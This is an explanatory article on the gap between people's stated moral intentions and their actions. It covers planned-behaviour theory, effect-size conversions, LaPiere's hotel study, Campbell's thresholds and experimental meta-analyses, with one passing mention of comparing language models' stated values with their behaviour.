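# Do Stated Moral Intentions Predict Action? The Intention–Behaviour Gap and the Role of Moral Norms

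## What intentions, norms and gaps are, and how they are measured

The intention–behaviour gap is the extent to which people fail to do what they intend. Psychologists have studied it mostly in everyday behaviour that surveys can measure, such as exercise, voting and giving blood. People often describe the act they intend as a moral duty, and one might expect a sense of duty to make them more likely to do it. Researchers have recently asked a similar question about language models, AI systems trained to produce text, by comparing a model's stated values with its behaviour.

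Much of the vocabulary comes from the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s from earlier work with Martin Fishbein. *The Theory of Planned Behavior* (Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt, 2020) reports that more than 4,200 papers had examined the theory by April 2020.

### From a value to an act

Suppose Rosa tells a colleague that she will give blood. Her remark may reflect a value, a general standard that she applies to many acts, such as that people should help strangers in need. An attitude is narrower than a value and is her favourable or unfavourable evaluation of one object or action, here giving blood. An intention is a self-instruction to perform a particular action, a definition that Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, find in much of the literature. The behaviour is the donation itself, which the donor centre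 can confirm from its records.

Rosa can have any of these without the next. She may value helping strangers but dread needles, or think well of blood donation but be content to leave it to others. Questionnaires therefore measure attitude and intention with separate items. In the trial behind *Boosting Blood Donations Through Facebook Engagement*, participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the sentence "I intend to donate blood within the next 12 months". To measure attitude, the trial asked them to rate what donating in that period would be like for them, on scales such as useless to useful. A vaguer willingness is also common. In the German survey *"Blood for Blood"?*, 19.5% of respondents could imagine giving blood but had not yet managed to do it.

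Conner and Norman also distinguish goal intentions ("I intend to get fit") from behavioural intentions, which are intentions to perform a specific act. If Rosa had stated only a goal, such as doing more for other people, nobody could check whether she had kept her word. Ajzen, in *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, tells researchers to define the behaviour by its action, target, context and time before writing any items. For Rosa, that might be giving (action) blood (target) at the town donor centre (context) within three months (time).

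The intention item must then match on all four, which is called the principle of compatibility. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, illustrates it with charity. To predict who will donate money to the Red Cross, a researcher has to ask about donating money to the Red Cross, not about donating money in general or helping the Red Cross. If a researcher asked Rosa about "helping others" and then looked up her donor record, any gap they reported could come partly from the mismatched questions.

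How well intentions appear to predict behaviour also depends on how the behaviour is measured. Conner and Norman cite a review across many behaviours in which intention and perceived control together explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% in objectively measured behaviour. Part of the agreement between stated intentions and self-reported behaviour arises because the same person reports both.

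### Three kinds of norm

Rosa may also feel that she ought to give blood, and "ought" can mean several things. An injunctive norm is what she believes others approve of or expect. A typical item, from the scale in *Web-Based Short Video Intervention and Short Message Comparison of Repeat Blood Donation*, is "Most of the people who are important to me think I should donate blood." A descriptive norm is what she believes others do. Ajzen's sample item, written for patients recovering from surgery, is about whether most people like them exercised. Adapted for Rosa, it would be "Most people like me gave blood in the past twelve months."

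A moral norm, also called a personal norm, is a person's own sense of being obliged to act or refrain. The meta-analysis *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour* describes it as internalised rules or values that make people approve or disapprove of themselves for acting or failing to act. An item in the same style would be "I feel morally obliged to give blood in the next three months." Rosa could agree strongly even if her family thought donation foolish and none of her friends donated, because the item concerns her approval of herself.

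Published scales do not always keep these apart. The blood-donation scale just quoted includes "I think donating blood is about everyone" among its social-norm items, though a respondent could easily read it as a statement of principle. Reading the items behind a reported "norm" can show whether it is comparable with another study's.

In Ajzen's theory, the injunctive and descriptive norms together make up the subjective norm, or perceived social pressure. The moral norm is not part of the standard model. *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour* explains that researchers can add a variable to the theory if it could plausibly be a cause, predicts something the standard variables miss, and applies to a range of behaviours. Researchers have argued that a moral norm qualifies for conduct with an ethical component. They mostly mean that it helps to predict who forms an intention.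 Separate experiments and surveys have tested whether it also makes people more likely to carry out an intention.

### The theory of planned behaviour as two equations

In its simplest form the theory is a pair of weighted sums:

I = w₁A + w₂N + w₃C

B = w₄I + w₅C

I is intention, A attitude, N perceived social pressure, C perceived behavioural control (how far Rosa thinks giving blood is within her power) and B behaviour. Researchers estimate the weights from data, usually by regression. Each weight is the difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in that predictor when the other predictors are held constant. For example, w₁ is the difference in intention that goes with a one-unit difference in attitude among people who feel the same pressure and control.

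Ajzen expects the weights to vary with the behaviour and the situation, and in some applications only attitude has a significant effect on intention. To test a moral norm, researchers add a term w₆M to the first equation, where w₆ measures what the norm contributes beyond the three standard predictors.

In this invented example, every variable is measured in standard deviations from the average. The first equation weights attitude at 0.5, pressure at 0.2 and perceived control at 0.3. The second weights intention at 0.4 and perceived control at 0.2. Rosa's attitude is one standard deviation above average, the pressure on her is average, and her perceived control is one below because the centre closes before she leaves work. Her intention is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, a little above average, but her predicted behaviour is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.12, a little below. So someone with a sincere, above-average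 intention to donate can still be predicted to donate less than average.

Each of the three predictors is based on beliefs. The study *Intention to donate blood and its predictors among adults of Gondar city* measured five beliefs about the consequences of donating, multiplied each by how good or bad the respondent judged that consequence, and added the products to get an indirect score for attitude. Ajzen's questionnaire has similar pairs of questions for pressure (what respondents believe their doctor thinks they should do, and how much they want to comply) and for control (whether they believe they will have the strength, and how much that would help).

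Perceived control has two roles in the second equation. Where people judge their situation accurately, it stands in for actual control, which is hard to measure. It should also act as a moderator, a variable that changes how strongly one thing predicts another. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues state the prediction that people are more likely to act on their intentions when perceived control is high. The sum above doesn't include this effect, so researchers who test it add a product term, I × C. Across 36 tests that Conner and Norman cite, the slope from intention to behaviour was 0.42 for people one standard deviation below average in perceived control and 0.56 for people one above. The difference is modest but in the expected direction, and intention still predicted behaviour when perceived control was low.

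### Correlation, variance explained and d

A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers compute it by converting each person's two scores into standard deviations from the group's average, multiplying the pair, and averaging the products. If people with stronger intentions also tend to donate more, r is positive.

Squaring a correlation, r, gives the share of variance explained, which is the proportion of the variation between people in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Rhodes and Yao (2015), in *Models accounting for intention-behavior discordance in the physical activity domain*, quote a correlation of 0.48 between intention and physical activity. Intention therefore explains about 23% of the variance in physical activity, leaving about 77% unexplained.

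The standardised difference, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If people who saw a donation campaign average 3.9 on a five-point intention scale, people who did not see it average 3.5, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5. Researchers usually report d for experiments because experiments compare a treated group with a control group. When the two groups are equal in size, r = d/√(d² + 4) converts d to r, so a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of 0.24.

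### Turning a correlation into people

A lay reader can't work out from any of these figures how many people do what. Squared correlations are especially likely to mislead because they make useful effects look negligible. Rosenthal and Rubin (1982) proposed the binomial effect size display as a remedy in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*. The average effect of psychotherapy was then about r = 0.32, or "only 10% of the variance". The display presents the same correlation as improvement rates of 66% with treatment and 34% without.

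The rule is 50% plus or minus half of r. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD) to Present the Magnitude*, reproduce the derivation, which is short. Take 100 people with high intentions and 100 with low, and suppose that exactly 100 of the 200 act. If *a* of the high intenders act, then 100 − *a* of them do not, 100 − *a* of the low intenders do, and *a* of the low intenders do not. The correlation for a two-by-two table (the phi coefficient) multiplies the two matching cells, subtracts the product of the two mismatched cells, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

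r = [a² − (100 − a)²] / 10,000 = a/50 − 1

So a = 50 + 50r. With r = 0.53, about 76 of 100 high intenders act, compared with 24 of 100 low intenders. With r = 0.04, the figures are 52 and 48.

| r | Variance explained | d | High intenders who act, per 100 | Low intenders who act, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.08 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.41 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.32 | 10% | 0.68 | 66 | 34 |
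| 0.53 | 28% | 1.25 | 76.5 | 23.5 |

Even the small effect in the top row can matter. Rosenthal (1990) describes a trial of aspirin against heart attacks in which an r of 0.034 was enough to make it unethical to keep giving half of the participating physicians a placebo. A small shift across many people is worth having when the pill is cheap and the outcome is grave. But a split of 52 against 48 predicts what Rosa will do barely better than a coin toss.

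The rule assumes that half of the people count as high intenders and that half act, and the percentages mean little without these assumptions. When the real split is different, the display shows the table that would produce the same correlation under an even split, not the actual counts. Randolph and Edmondson report that one critic, McGraw, complained that this distorts the original data badly enough to mislead. By their account, Rosenthal conceded that a difference in raw proportions or a relative risk is the better figure when the split is very lopsided.

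Most intention scales are graded, but the binomial effect size display treats intention as either high or low. It converts a correlation of 0.53 into an evenly split yes-or-no table, which gives the figure of 76%. Splitting graded scores at the median gives a different result. If intention and behaviour both follow a bell curve with the same correlation, a person above the median in intention has a 68% chance of being above the median in behaviour, by the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

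The rule works well when the margins are even. The study *Cardiovascular risk profile* classified 989 people with at least one risk factor for heart disease. Of the 498 with a high intention to be physically active, 394 (79%) reported being active, compared with 118 (24%) of the 491 with a low intention. The correlation is 0.55, from which the rule would give 78% and 22%. The survey was cross-sectional, measuring intention and activity at the same time, so these figures test the rule's arithmetic but provide little evidence about whether intention predicts later activity.

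### When the correlation and the follow-through rate disagree

The other common measure of the gap is the share of intenders who do not act, which requires a cut-off for who counts as an intender. The student survey *From Intention to Enactment* used an average intention score of 4.0 as the cut-off and sorted 1,670 students into four groups: 43.2% were intenders who exercised regularly, 23.8% were intenders who did not, 24.7% were inactive non-intenders, and 8.3% were non-intenders who exercised anyway. The gap was therefore 23.8 out of 67.0, or 35% of intenders. A stricter cut-off would leave a smaller group with stronger intentions, and probably a smaller gap.

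Some researchers count mismatches in both directions. *Who follows through?*, a study of organ-donor registration, also counts people with weak intentions who act anyway as part of the gap. By that definition, the students' mismatches make up 32% of the whole sample.

Intention and behaviour can be highly correlated even when most people who intend to act don't. Suppose 100 people intend to give blood and 100 do not, and that 40 of the intenders donate and none of the others do. The correlation is 0.50, which is high by the standards of this field, even though 60% of the intenders failed to act. It is high because not intending to donate predicts not donating so well. Rhodes and Yao describe a similar pattern in exercise, where almost nobody is active without intending to be, yet 48% of intenders do not follow through.

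With graded measures, intentions can correlate perfectly with behaviour even when everyone falls short of them. If four people plan two, four, six and eight donations over the next few years and give one, two, three and four, the correlation is 1, although each person has made only half the donations they planned. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes and Artifacts* explains that correlations are standardised, which removes the location and scale of the two measures. The correlation therefore shows only whether people who intended to do more did more than those who intended to do less.

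The reverse can happen when almost everyone in a group intends to act. If 190 of 200 people intend to donate, and 171 of them do so along with 8 of the 10 who did not intend to, then 90% of intenders have acted as they intended, but the correlation between intention and donation is 0.07. There are too few non-intenders for intention to account for much of the variation in the group. McGrath and Meyer, in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, show that r and d can diverge for this reason, since they are not equally sensitive to how evenly a yes-or-no variable divides the sample.

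When nearly everyone intends to act, the correlation between intention and action can also be low where few people follow through. In *Physical activity behavior pathway from intention to action in older adults*, 332 of 372 older adults intended to be active, but only 60 of those 332 reached the recommended level, a gap of 82%. With intention and action each scored yes or no, the correlation could have been at most 0.15, and only if none of the other 40 had been active. If all 372 had intended to be active, no correlation could have been computed, however many of them were active.

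## LaPiere's hotels: a stated policy and an actual customer

In the 1920s psychologists learned to measure attitudes with questionnaires, and most of them assumed that the scores would predict people's behaviour. Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, doubted it. In 1928 he had asked people in France and England whether they would admit a non-white guest to a hotel, and found that their answers agreed with the policies of hotels in each country. But a hotel's policy is also a verbal response, as the lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour* point out, so he still needed to see what happened when a guest arrived.

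### The journeys and the letters

Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere travelled widely across the United States with a young Chinese couple. *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017) describes them as students. American law at the time restricted Chinese immigration and barred Chinese people from owning land, and LaPiere worried about how hotels and restaurants would treat his companions.

The three of them visited 251 establishments: 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes, and 184 restaurants and cafés. One, which LaPiere described as a "rather inferior auto-camp", turned them away. He judged that they had received "more than ordinary consideration" in 72 of the restaurants and cafés.

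Six months after each visit, he wrote to 250 of the places to ask, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He got 128 replies. He also collected 128 replies from places the couple had never visited.

| Reply | Places visited | Places not visited |
|---|---|---|
| No | 118 | 113 |
| Not sure | 9 | 14 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 |

Of the visited places that replied, 92% said they would refuse guests much like the ones they had already served. The unvisited places work as a control. The two columns barely differ, which suggests that meeting the couple did not change owners' minds.

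Some owners stated such policies in print. In 1939, the editor of a trade journal asked owners of tourist courts what they would do about a white family travelling with a black maid. The Society for Commercial Archeology reproduces answers from seven of them. Three said they would not take black guests under any circumstances, and one of these, in New Mexico, described a "strict rule" that also covered Chinese guests.

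### What is wrong with the comparison

LaPiere did not establish that the person who answered the letter was the person who had served the couple. The psychologist Ronald Dillehay raised this objection in 1973 (recounted in Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021, *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*). A desk clerk or waiter dealt with the couple, and an owner or manager probably answered the letter. If the clerk ignored the owner's rule or had never heard of it, nobody failed to do what he said he would. The result would then show that a business didn't enforce its policy, which is not an intention–behaviour gap.

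The visitors also differed from whatever the letter brought to mind. They were well dressed and personable, spoke English without an accent and were, in LaPiere's phrase, "skillful smilers". LaPiere, a white American academic, was usually with them, but his presence can't be the whole explanation, because the couple got service 31 times without him. An owner who pictured somebody quite different when he read "members of the Chinese race" could have answered the letter honestly and still welcomed these two.

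Two other faults matter less. Attitudes might have changed over the six months, though that is probably too short a time for so large a change. Also, 122 of the 250 places never replied. Even if all of them would have answered "yes", 118 of the 250, or 47%, would still have contradicted their own conduct.

The results also can't be used to calculate a correlation between replies and behaviour. The 250 letters apparently went to every place except the one that had refused, so every business that replied had behaved in the same way. The study shows a large gap between the overall rates of stated and actual refusal, but it can't show whether the less hostile replies came from the more welcoming hotels.

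Most research on moral intentions focuses on people who do less than they profess, but these businesses behaved better than their stated policy. The Frankfurt slides present LaPiere's study alongside research from the 1980s onwards in which many white people say they are not prejudiced while landlords still discriminate against applicants with Arab or Black names.

### Attitude or intention?

Textbooks usually present LaPiere's study, "Attitudes vs. Actions", as proof that attitudes and actions can differ. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this is a misreading. For LaPiere, an attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, so the hotels' conduct was the evidence of their attitude, and the discrepancy was between that attitude and their questionnaire answers. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further and argues that if we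 can infer attitudes only from behaviour, it makes no sense to ask whether the two agree.

LaPiere's letter asked owners whether they would accept Chinese guests, not what they thought of them, so by present definitions it measured intention rather than attitude. Ajzen and colleagues therefore call his result a *literal inconsistency*, in which people say they will do one thing but do another. They use *evaluative inconsistency* for cases where a general attitude, such as a favourable view of the church, fails to predict a particular act, such as giving it money. The two need different explanations, but the early literature mostly treated them as the same.

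### Corey's students and Wicker's review

Stephen Corey's 1937 study of cheating measured attitudes and conduct in the same college students, so it avoided LaPiere's problem of not knowing who had answered the questionnaire. Corey measured the students' attitudes to cheating at the start of the semester, then let them score their own tests, which gave them repeated opportunities to cheat. According to Ajzen and colleagues, he had expected the attitudes to predict the cheating and was dismayed to find virtually no correlation. Students who strongly condemned cheating were about as likely to cheat as students who did not. Of the early studies, this one comes closest to testing a moral conviction.

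By the late 1960s researchers had published at least 45 studies that measured attitudes and then observed behaviour. They had tried to use job satisfaction to predict absence from work, and attitudes to unions to predict attendance at union meetings. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed these studies and reported that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". The Frankfurt slides give his average as about 0.15, which is a split of roughly 57 against 43 on the binomial effect size display. Wicker doubted whether people have stable underlying attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do.

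Wicker's review caused "a real fracas among scholars", according to *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017). A year earlier, the psychologist Gordon Allport had called attitude the most indispensable concept in American social psychology. Herbert Kelman complained in 1974 that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, where attitudes and behaviour agreed better. Another review, *Attitudes and behavior*, found that most studies gave positive results, large enough to suggest a causal link but too small for attitude questions to replace measures of behaviour.

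Researchers suspected that people had given respectable answers instead of true ones, so they tried disguised questionnaires and physical signs such as sweating palms and dilated pupils. In the few studies that compared the two kinds of questions, plain ones predicted behaviour better than disguised ones. Concealment would also be an odd explanation of LaPiere's result, since the owners put their prejudice in writing.

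### Campbell's two thresholds

Donald Campbell had already proposed a different explanation in 1963, that a verbal answer and an act can express the same disposition, but one may be harder to produce than the other. For example, it is harder to say "no" to two polite people standing at the desk than to write it in reply to a stranger's letter.

Suppose each owner has some degree of prejudice, *p*. The owner refuses by letter if *p* is above a low threshold, L, and refuses in person only if *p* is above a higher one, F. An owner below L accepts the couple both times, and an owner above F refuses both times. An owner between L and F refuses by letter and then serves them. Campbell regarded this inconsistency as only apparent, since the owner's prejudice and the two thresholds stay the same throughout. The account rules out an owner who accepts by letter and then refuses in person.

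By this argument, about nine in ten of LaPiere's businesses fell between the two thresholds and almost none above F. That is believable if refusing someone face to face is very hard. Howerton, Meltzer and Olson found something similar in 2012 when they asked bed-and-breakfasts for a honeymoon booking, in a study that Ajzen and colleagues treat as a modern replication. By email, owners declined or ignored a man with a male partner more often than a man with a female partner, but they treated women the same whether their partner was male or female. By telephone, a separate sample of owners accepted every caller. Both the emails and the calls were real requests for a room, so the difference can't be between talk and action. It fits Campbell's idea that refusing gets harder as contact becomes more direct.

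LaPiere's own data cannot test this idea. If he wrote only to places that had served the couple, the combination the idea rules out could not have appeared. A study by Lawrence Linn (1965) is more useful. He asked female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man for various purposes connected with improving race relations. Almost all of those who said they were unwilling later signed very few releases, but only about half of those who said they were highly willing followed through. Thresholds predict this lopsided pattern when agreeing is easy and signing is hard.

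Campbell's account also implies that people who say yes and then don't act should have middling attitudes. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal tested this in 2004 by asking people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Those who agreed to the hypothetical contribution but declined the real one had attitudes to contributing no less favourable than those of people who agreed both times. Paschal Sheeran found much the same when he reanalysed data on exercise. In support of Campbell, Florian Kaiser and colleagues ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty and could predict fairly well which of them a given person would perform. But they inferred each person's disposition from the behaviours themselves, so their success shows that the behaviours follow an order of difficulty, without showing that separately stated attitudes match them. Thresholds probably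 explain some broken intentions, but they don't explain why some people with attitudes as favourable as anyone else's still don't pay.

The threshold argument explains the direction of the mismatch LaPiere found and why it was nearly universal, but not why refusing guests at the desk was so hard. The owners may have wanted the money, or politeness may have outweighed their prejudice once a guest was standing in front of them.

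### General attitudes and specific acts

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, answered Wicker by examining what the studies had measured. They found strong relations only where the attitude and the behaviour matched in at least target and action, two of the four elements in the principle of compatibility. In most of the studies Wicker reviewed, researchers had violated that principle by measuring a broad attitude, for instance towards Black Americans, and then observing one convenient act, such as whether the person signed a petition to extend library hours after seeing a Black student sign it.

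In 1979, Davidson and Jaccard showed that attitudes predict behaviour better when the question matches the behaviour more closely. They asked married women several increasingly precise questions and recorded who used oral contraceptives over the next two years. Attitude to birth control correlated with use at 0.08, and attitude to oral contraceptives at 0.32. Asking about *using* oral contraceptives raised the correlation to 0.53, and specifying the two-year period raised it only to 0.57. Stephen Kraus found a similar pattern in a 1995 meta-analysis. In eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude matched the act, attitudes to the act correlated with it at 0.54, and general attitudes at 0.13.

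Corey's study can be read this way. Suppose he had started with a vague moral statement and made it more specific one element at a time. The wording here is invented.

| Statement put to the student | Element added | How a student could agree and still change an answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dishonesty is wrong." | none | He doesn't think of fixing a careless slip as dishonest. |
| "It would be wrong for me to change my answers after a test." | action | He is thinking of final examinations. |
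| "… after a psychology test." | target | He is thinking of tests that the teacher marks. |
| "… when I am marking it myself in class." | context | He makes an exception for a week when he was ill. |
| "… on any test this semester." | time | He believes it is wrong and does it anyway. |

The last row is the only one in which the student clearly acted against what he said. In the others, some or all of the apparent inconsistency could arise because the researcher and the student meant different things. To turn the last statement into an intention, Corey would have had to ask students whether they agreed with "I intend to leave my answers as they are whenever I mark my own psychology test this semester." A student who agreed and then altered his answers would be literally inconsistent.

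The final statement is so precise that it doesn't show whether the student would copy an essay or lie to a friend, and asking about it might have warned Corey's students that someone was checking. A researcher interested in honesty in general has to compare general attitudes with general conduct, by observing many acts and adding them up. Fishbein and Ajzen made this kind of comparison for religion in 1974. General attitudes to religion were typically poor predictors of any one of 100 religious behaviours, but they correlated at between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total. Participants reported their own behaviour, which probably raised the correlations somewhat.

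Compatibility therefore explains Corey and most of Wicker's review well, but it explains LaPiere less well. His letter already named the action (accept as guests) and the context (your establishment). It did not specify a time, and it described the target loosely. Ajzen pointed out in 1970 how far the phrase "members of the Chinese race" was from describing a prosperous, well-spoken couple with a white companion. That mismatch could explain the owners who had some other kind of guest in mind, but not an owner with a blanket rule like the one in New Mexico, which plainly covered the couple. Neither reply answers Dillehay's objection, because both thresholds and matched questions assume that the person who states the intention is the person who later acts, and nobody knows how often that was true in LaPiere's hotels.

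## Forty-seven experiments that changed intentions and then measured behaviour

Later researchers avoided the main uncertainty in LaPiere's study by questioning people and then recording what those same people did. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses of such research, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behaviour (reported in Sheeran and Webb, 2016, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*). Intention therefore explained about 28% of the variance in behaviour, while the attitudes in Wicker's review had rarely explained as much as 10%.

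More recent averages are lower. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, pooled six meta-analyses covering 465 studies and got an average of 0.42. The drop from self-reported to observed behaviour is steeper in some fields than in others. For physical activity, intention and perceived control together explain 26% of the variance in self-reported behaviour and 12% in observed behaviour, according to Conner and Norman's 2022 review.

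### Why the correlation could mislead

Suppose Rosa has given blood every spring for ten years. If a researcher asks, she will say she intends to give again, and she will probably donate. Her routine could explain both the answer and the donation, with the intention contributing nothing. Asking her in advance ensures that this year's donation didn't cause her answer, but it doesn't rule out her routine as the cause of both.

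A shared cause of this kind could in principle produce the whole correlation. If past behaviour correlated at 0.73 with both intention and later behaviour, those two links alone would make intention and later behaviour correlate at 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53.

Researchers can check for this by holding past behaviour constant. In the 239 studies that did so, the correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.22, about half the overall figure. Intention therefore explained only about 5% of the variance that past behaviour left unexplained. This test may slightly understate how well intention predicts behaviour. Conner and Norman point out, in discussing attitudes, that researchers usually measure past and later behaviour in the same way, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

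Past behaviour is only one of the things that could affect both what Rosa intends and what she does. Her health, working hours and conscientiousness could too, and no survey can hold everything constant. Researchers can instead randomly assign people to treatments that change some people's intentions and not others'.

### What Webb and Sheeran did

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experimental tests of whether strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour. In each test, researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, the treatment strengthened intentions by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers then compared the two groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intention by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average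 treated person scored higher than 75% of the comparison group on intention, but higher than only 64% on behaviour.

Taken alone, the results of the 47 experiments are what one would expect if Sheeran's correlation were entirely causal. If raising intention by one standard deviation raises behaviour by 0.53 of a standard deviation, then an increase of 0.66 in intention should produce an increase of 0.35 in behaviour, and the observed increase was 0.36. Psychologists usually cite this result as evidence that changing an intention has less effect than the correlations suggest. Conner and Norman's 2022 review, for example, compares correlations of 0.08 to 0.18 from experiments with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 from surveys. But that comparison understates the effect of changing intention, because the treatments moved intention by only part of a standard deviation.

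The better reason for caution is that behaviour also changed in 15 other experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, in which the treatment did not significantly change intentions. Intention rose by only 0.07 standard deviations in these, but behaviour rose by 0.20. The treatments must have affected behaviour in some other way, perhaps by making people more confident that they could act. Intention rose by 0.59 more in the 47 experiments than in these 15, and behaviour by 0.16 more, which is about 0.27 per standard deviation of intention. That is half of what the raw correlation implies and close to the 0.22 that remains after allowing for past behaviour.

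This calculation is rough because the two sets of experiments tested different treatments on different behaviours. Selecting experiments for a significant change in intention also tends to pick out those where chance exaggerated that change, so the true change in behaviour per standard deviation of change in intention may be somewhat higher.

Webb and Sheeran also found that the change in intention accounted for only part of the treatments' effect on behaviour. Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects. But a more intensive programme may well strengthen intentions, teach skills and supply reminders all at once, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of intention either.

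Two later reviews used much the same method on narrower sets of behaviours. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) analysed experiments on physical activity. McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, covered both physical activity and diet. Conner and Norman report the results of both reviews in their 2025 review.

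| Review | Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, intention changed | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Webb and Sheeran, intention not significantly changed | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The effect on physical activity in the third row is very small, a split of about 54 against 46 on the binomial effect size display. This estimate comes from only 11 experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that the average of 0.36 applies to any particular behaviour.

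### When a changed intention made less difference

Webb and Sheeran identified several moderators, which the US National Cancer Institute summarises in a guide to measuring intentions. A change in intention had less effect on behaviour when more than 11.5 weeks passed between the two measurements. It also had less effect on habitual acts, such as wearing a seat belt, on acts over which people had little control, and on risky acts in company, such as smoking or sex without a condom.

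The psychologists Frederick Gibbons and Meg Gerrard had an explanation for the last of these. Most adolescents say they don't intend to take such risks, but many take them when the chance arises. Gibbons and Gerrard argued that these teenagers are reacting to a situation rather than carrying out a plan, so they described a risky situation and asked respondents what they would be willing to do in it. Willingness explained between 2% and more than 10% of the variance in behaviour beyond what intention explained, and it usually predicted adolescents' risky behaviour better than intention did. Intention became the better predictor as people grew older.

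Another remedy is to ask people what they expect to do instead of what they intend. A smoker who has failed to quit three times might sincerely intend to quit and still expect to fail. The two questions predict behaviour about equally well, and meta-analyses disagree about whether expectations predict it slightly better. People are poor at anticipating peer pressure or changes in their circumstances, just as they can be wrong about what they will do when acting rightly requires a sacrifice.

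### Who makes up the gap

The gap could come from people who intend to act and don't, or from people who act without intending to, and none of these averages distinguishes the two. Prestwich et al. (2015) credit Sheina Orbell and Sheeran with separating them in 1998, using the same four groups as the student exercise survey. Orbell and Sheeran called people who intended to act but did not *inclined abstainers*.

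Across a range of health behaviours, about half of the people with good intentions never acted on them, while the median share of non-intenders who did not act was 93%, according to Sheeran's 2002 figures, reported by the National Cancer Institute. In a group of 100 intenders and 100 non-intenders, that would make 50 inclined abstainers, who intended to act but did not, and only 7 people who acted without intending to. The inclined abstainers would account for 88% of the mismatches between intention and behaviour. The correlation between intention and behaviour in this group would be 0.48, close to Sheeran's 0.53.

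The most detailed figures are for physical activity. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) combined ten studies that measured whether people intended to meet public health guidelines and whether they did. A 2023 update, cited in *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026), covers 25 samples and 29,600 people.

| | 2013 (3,899 people) | 2023 update (29,600 people) |
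|---|---|---|
| Intended to and did | 42% | 38.7% |
| Intended to and did not | 36% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to but did | 2% | 4.2% |
| Did not intend to and did not | 21% | 26.0% |
| Share of intenders who did not act | 46% | 47.6% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because this kind of meta-analysis averages each share separately. The estimate of the gap barely changed with more than seven times as many people. People who exercised without intending to were still rare.

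Weaker reasons to act don't fully explain why inclined abstainers fail to act. In early work with the four groups, 57% of people who said they were willing to take a health test had not taken it a year later. The researchers had measured participants' beliefs about the health threat and the test. Those beliefs separated the four groups fairly well overall, but couldn't reliably distinguish willing people who took the test from those who did not. A campaign that only persuades people to want the test will therefore do little for those who already want it.

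### Why people who intend to act do not

Some people forget what they intended to do, even within seconds. Sheeran and Webb describe a 2003 experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended act after a five-second delay. When the researchers divided the participants' attention, 24% forgot.

Other people remember but miss the opportunity. This is more likely when the opportunity is brief or rare, or when there are several ways to act and the person has not chosen one. Many acts also need preparation. Someone who intends to use a condom has to have one and agree with a partner to use it, and even people with strong intentions often do neither. Some medical tests also require several steps, and people overestimate their chance of completing them all. A 90% chance of completing each of five stages gives only a 59% chance of completing all five. Intention explained about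 16% of the variance in cancer screening, less than in simpler behaviours.

Competing goals are a third cause. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) reviewed tests of what strengthens or weakens the link between intention and exercise. Conflict with other goals made a significant difference in six of nine tests. Goals can compete without the person noticing. In one experiment, subtly prompting people with the goal of moving fast made them less likely to carry out an intention to drive safely. When Conner and his colleagues asked people to prioritise one or two of their intended behaviours, people did more of those without doing less of the others.

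The conflict between what people want to do and what they think they should do is closest to a moral failure. Taylor, Webb and Sheeran found in 2014 that such conflicts can lead people to invent justifications for indulging themselves. A reminder would not help these people, because they know what they intended and have given themselves permission not to do it.

Habit has a more complicated effect. In the tests that Rhodes and colleagues reviewed, past behaviour strengthened the link between intention and exercise in four of fourteen and weakened it in seven. Sheeran and his colleagues proposed that both effects are real but occur at different stages. A person who has exercised a few times knows what it involves and forms a firmer intention. After many repetitions, the usual time and place trigger the behaviour whatever the person currently intends. Habit therefore opens a gap between intention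 and behaviour only when habit and intention conflict, as when somebody is trying to stop doing something.

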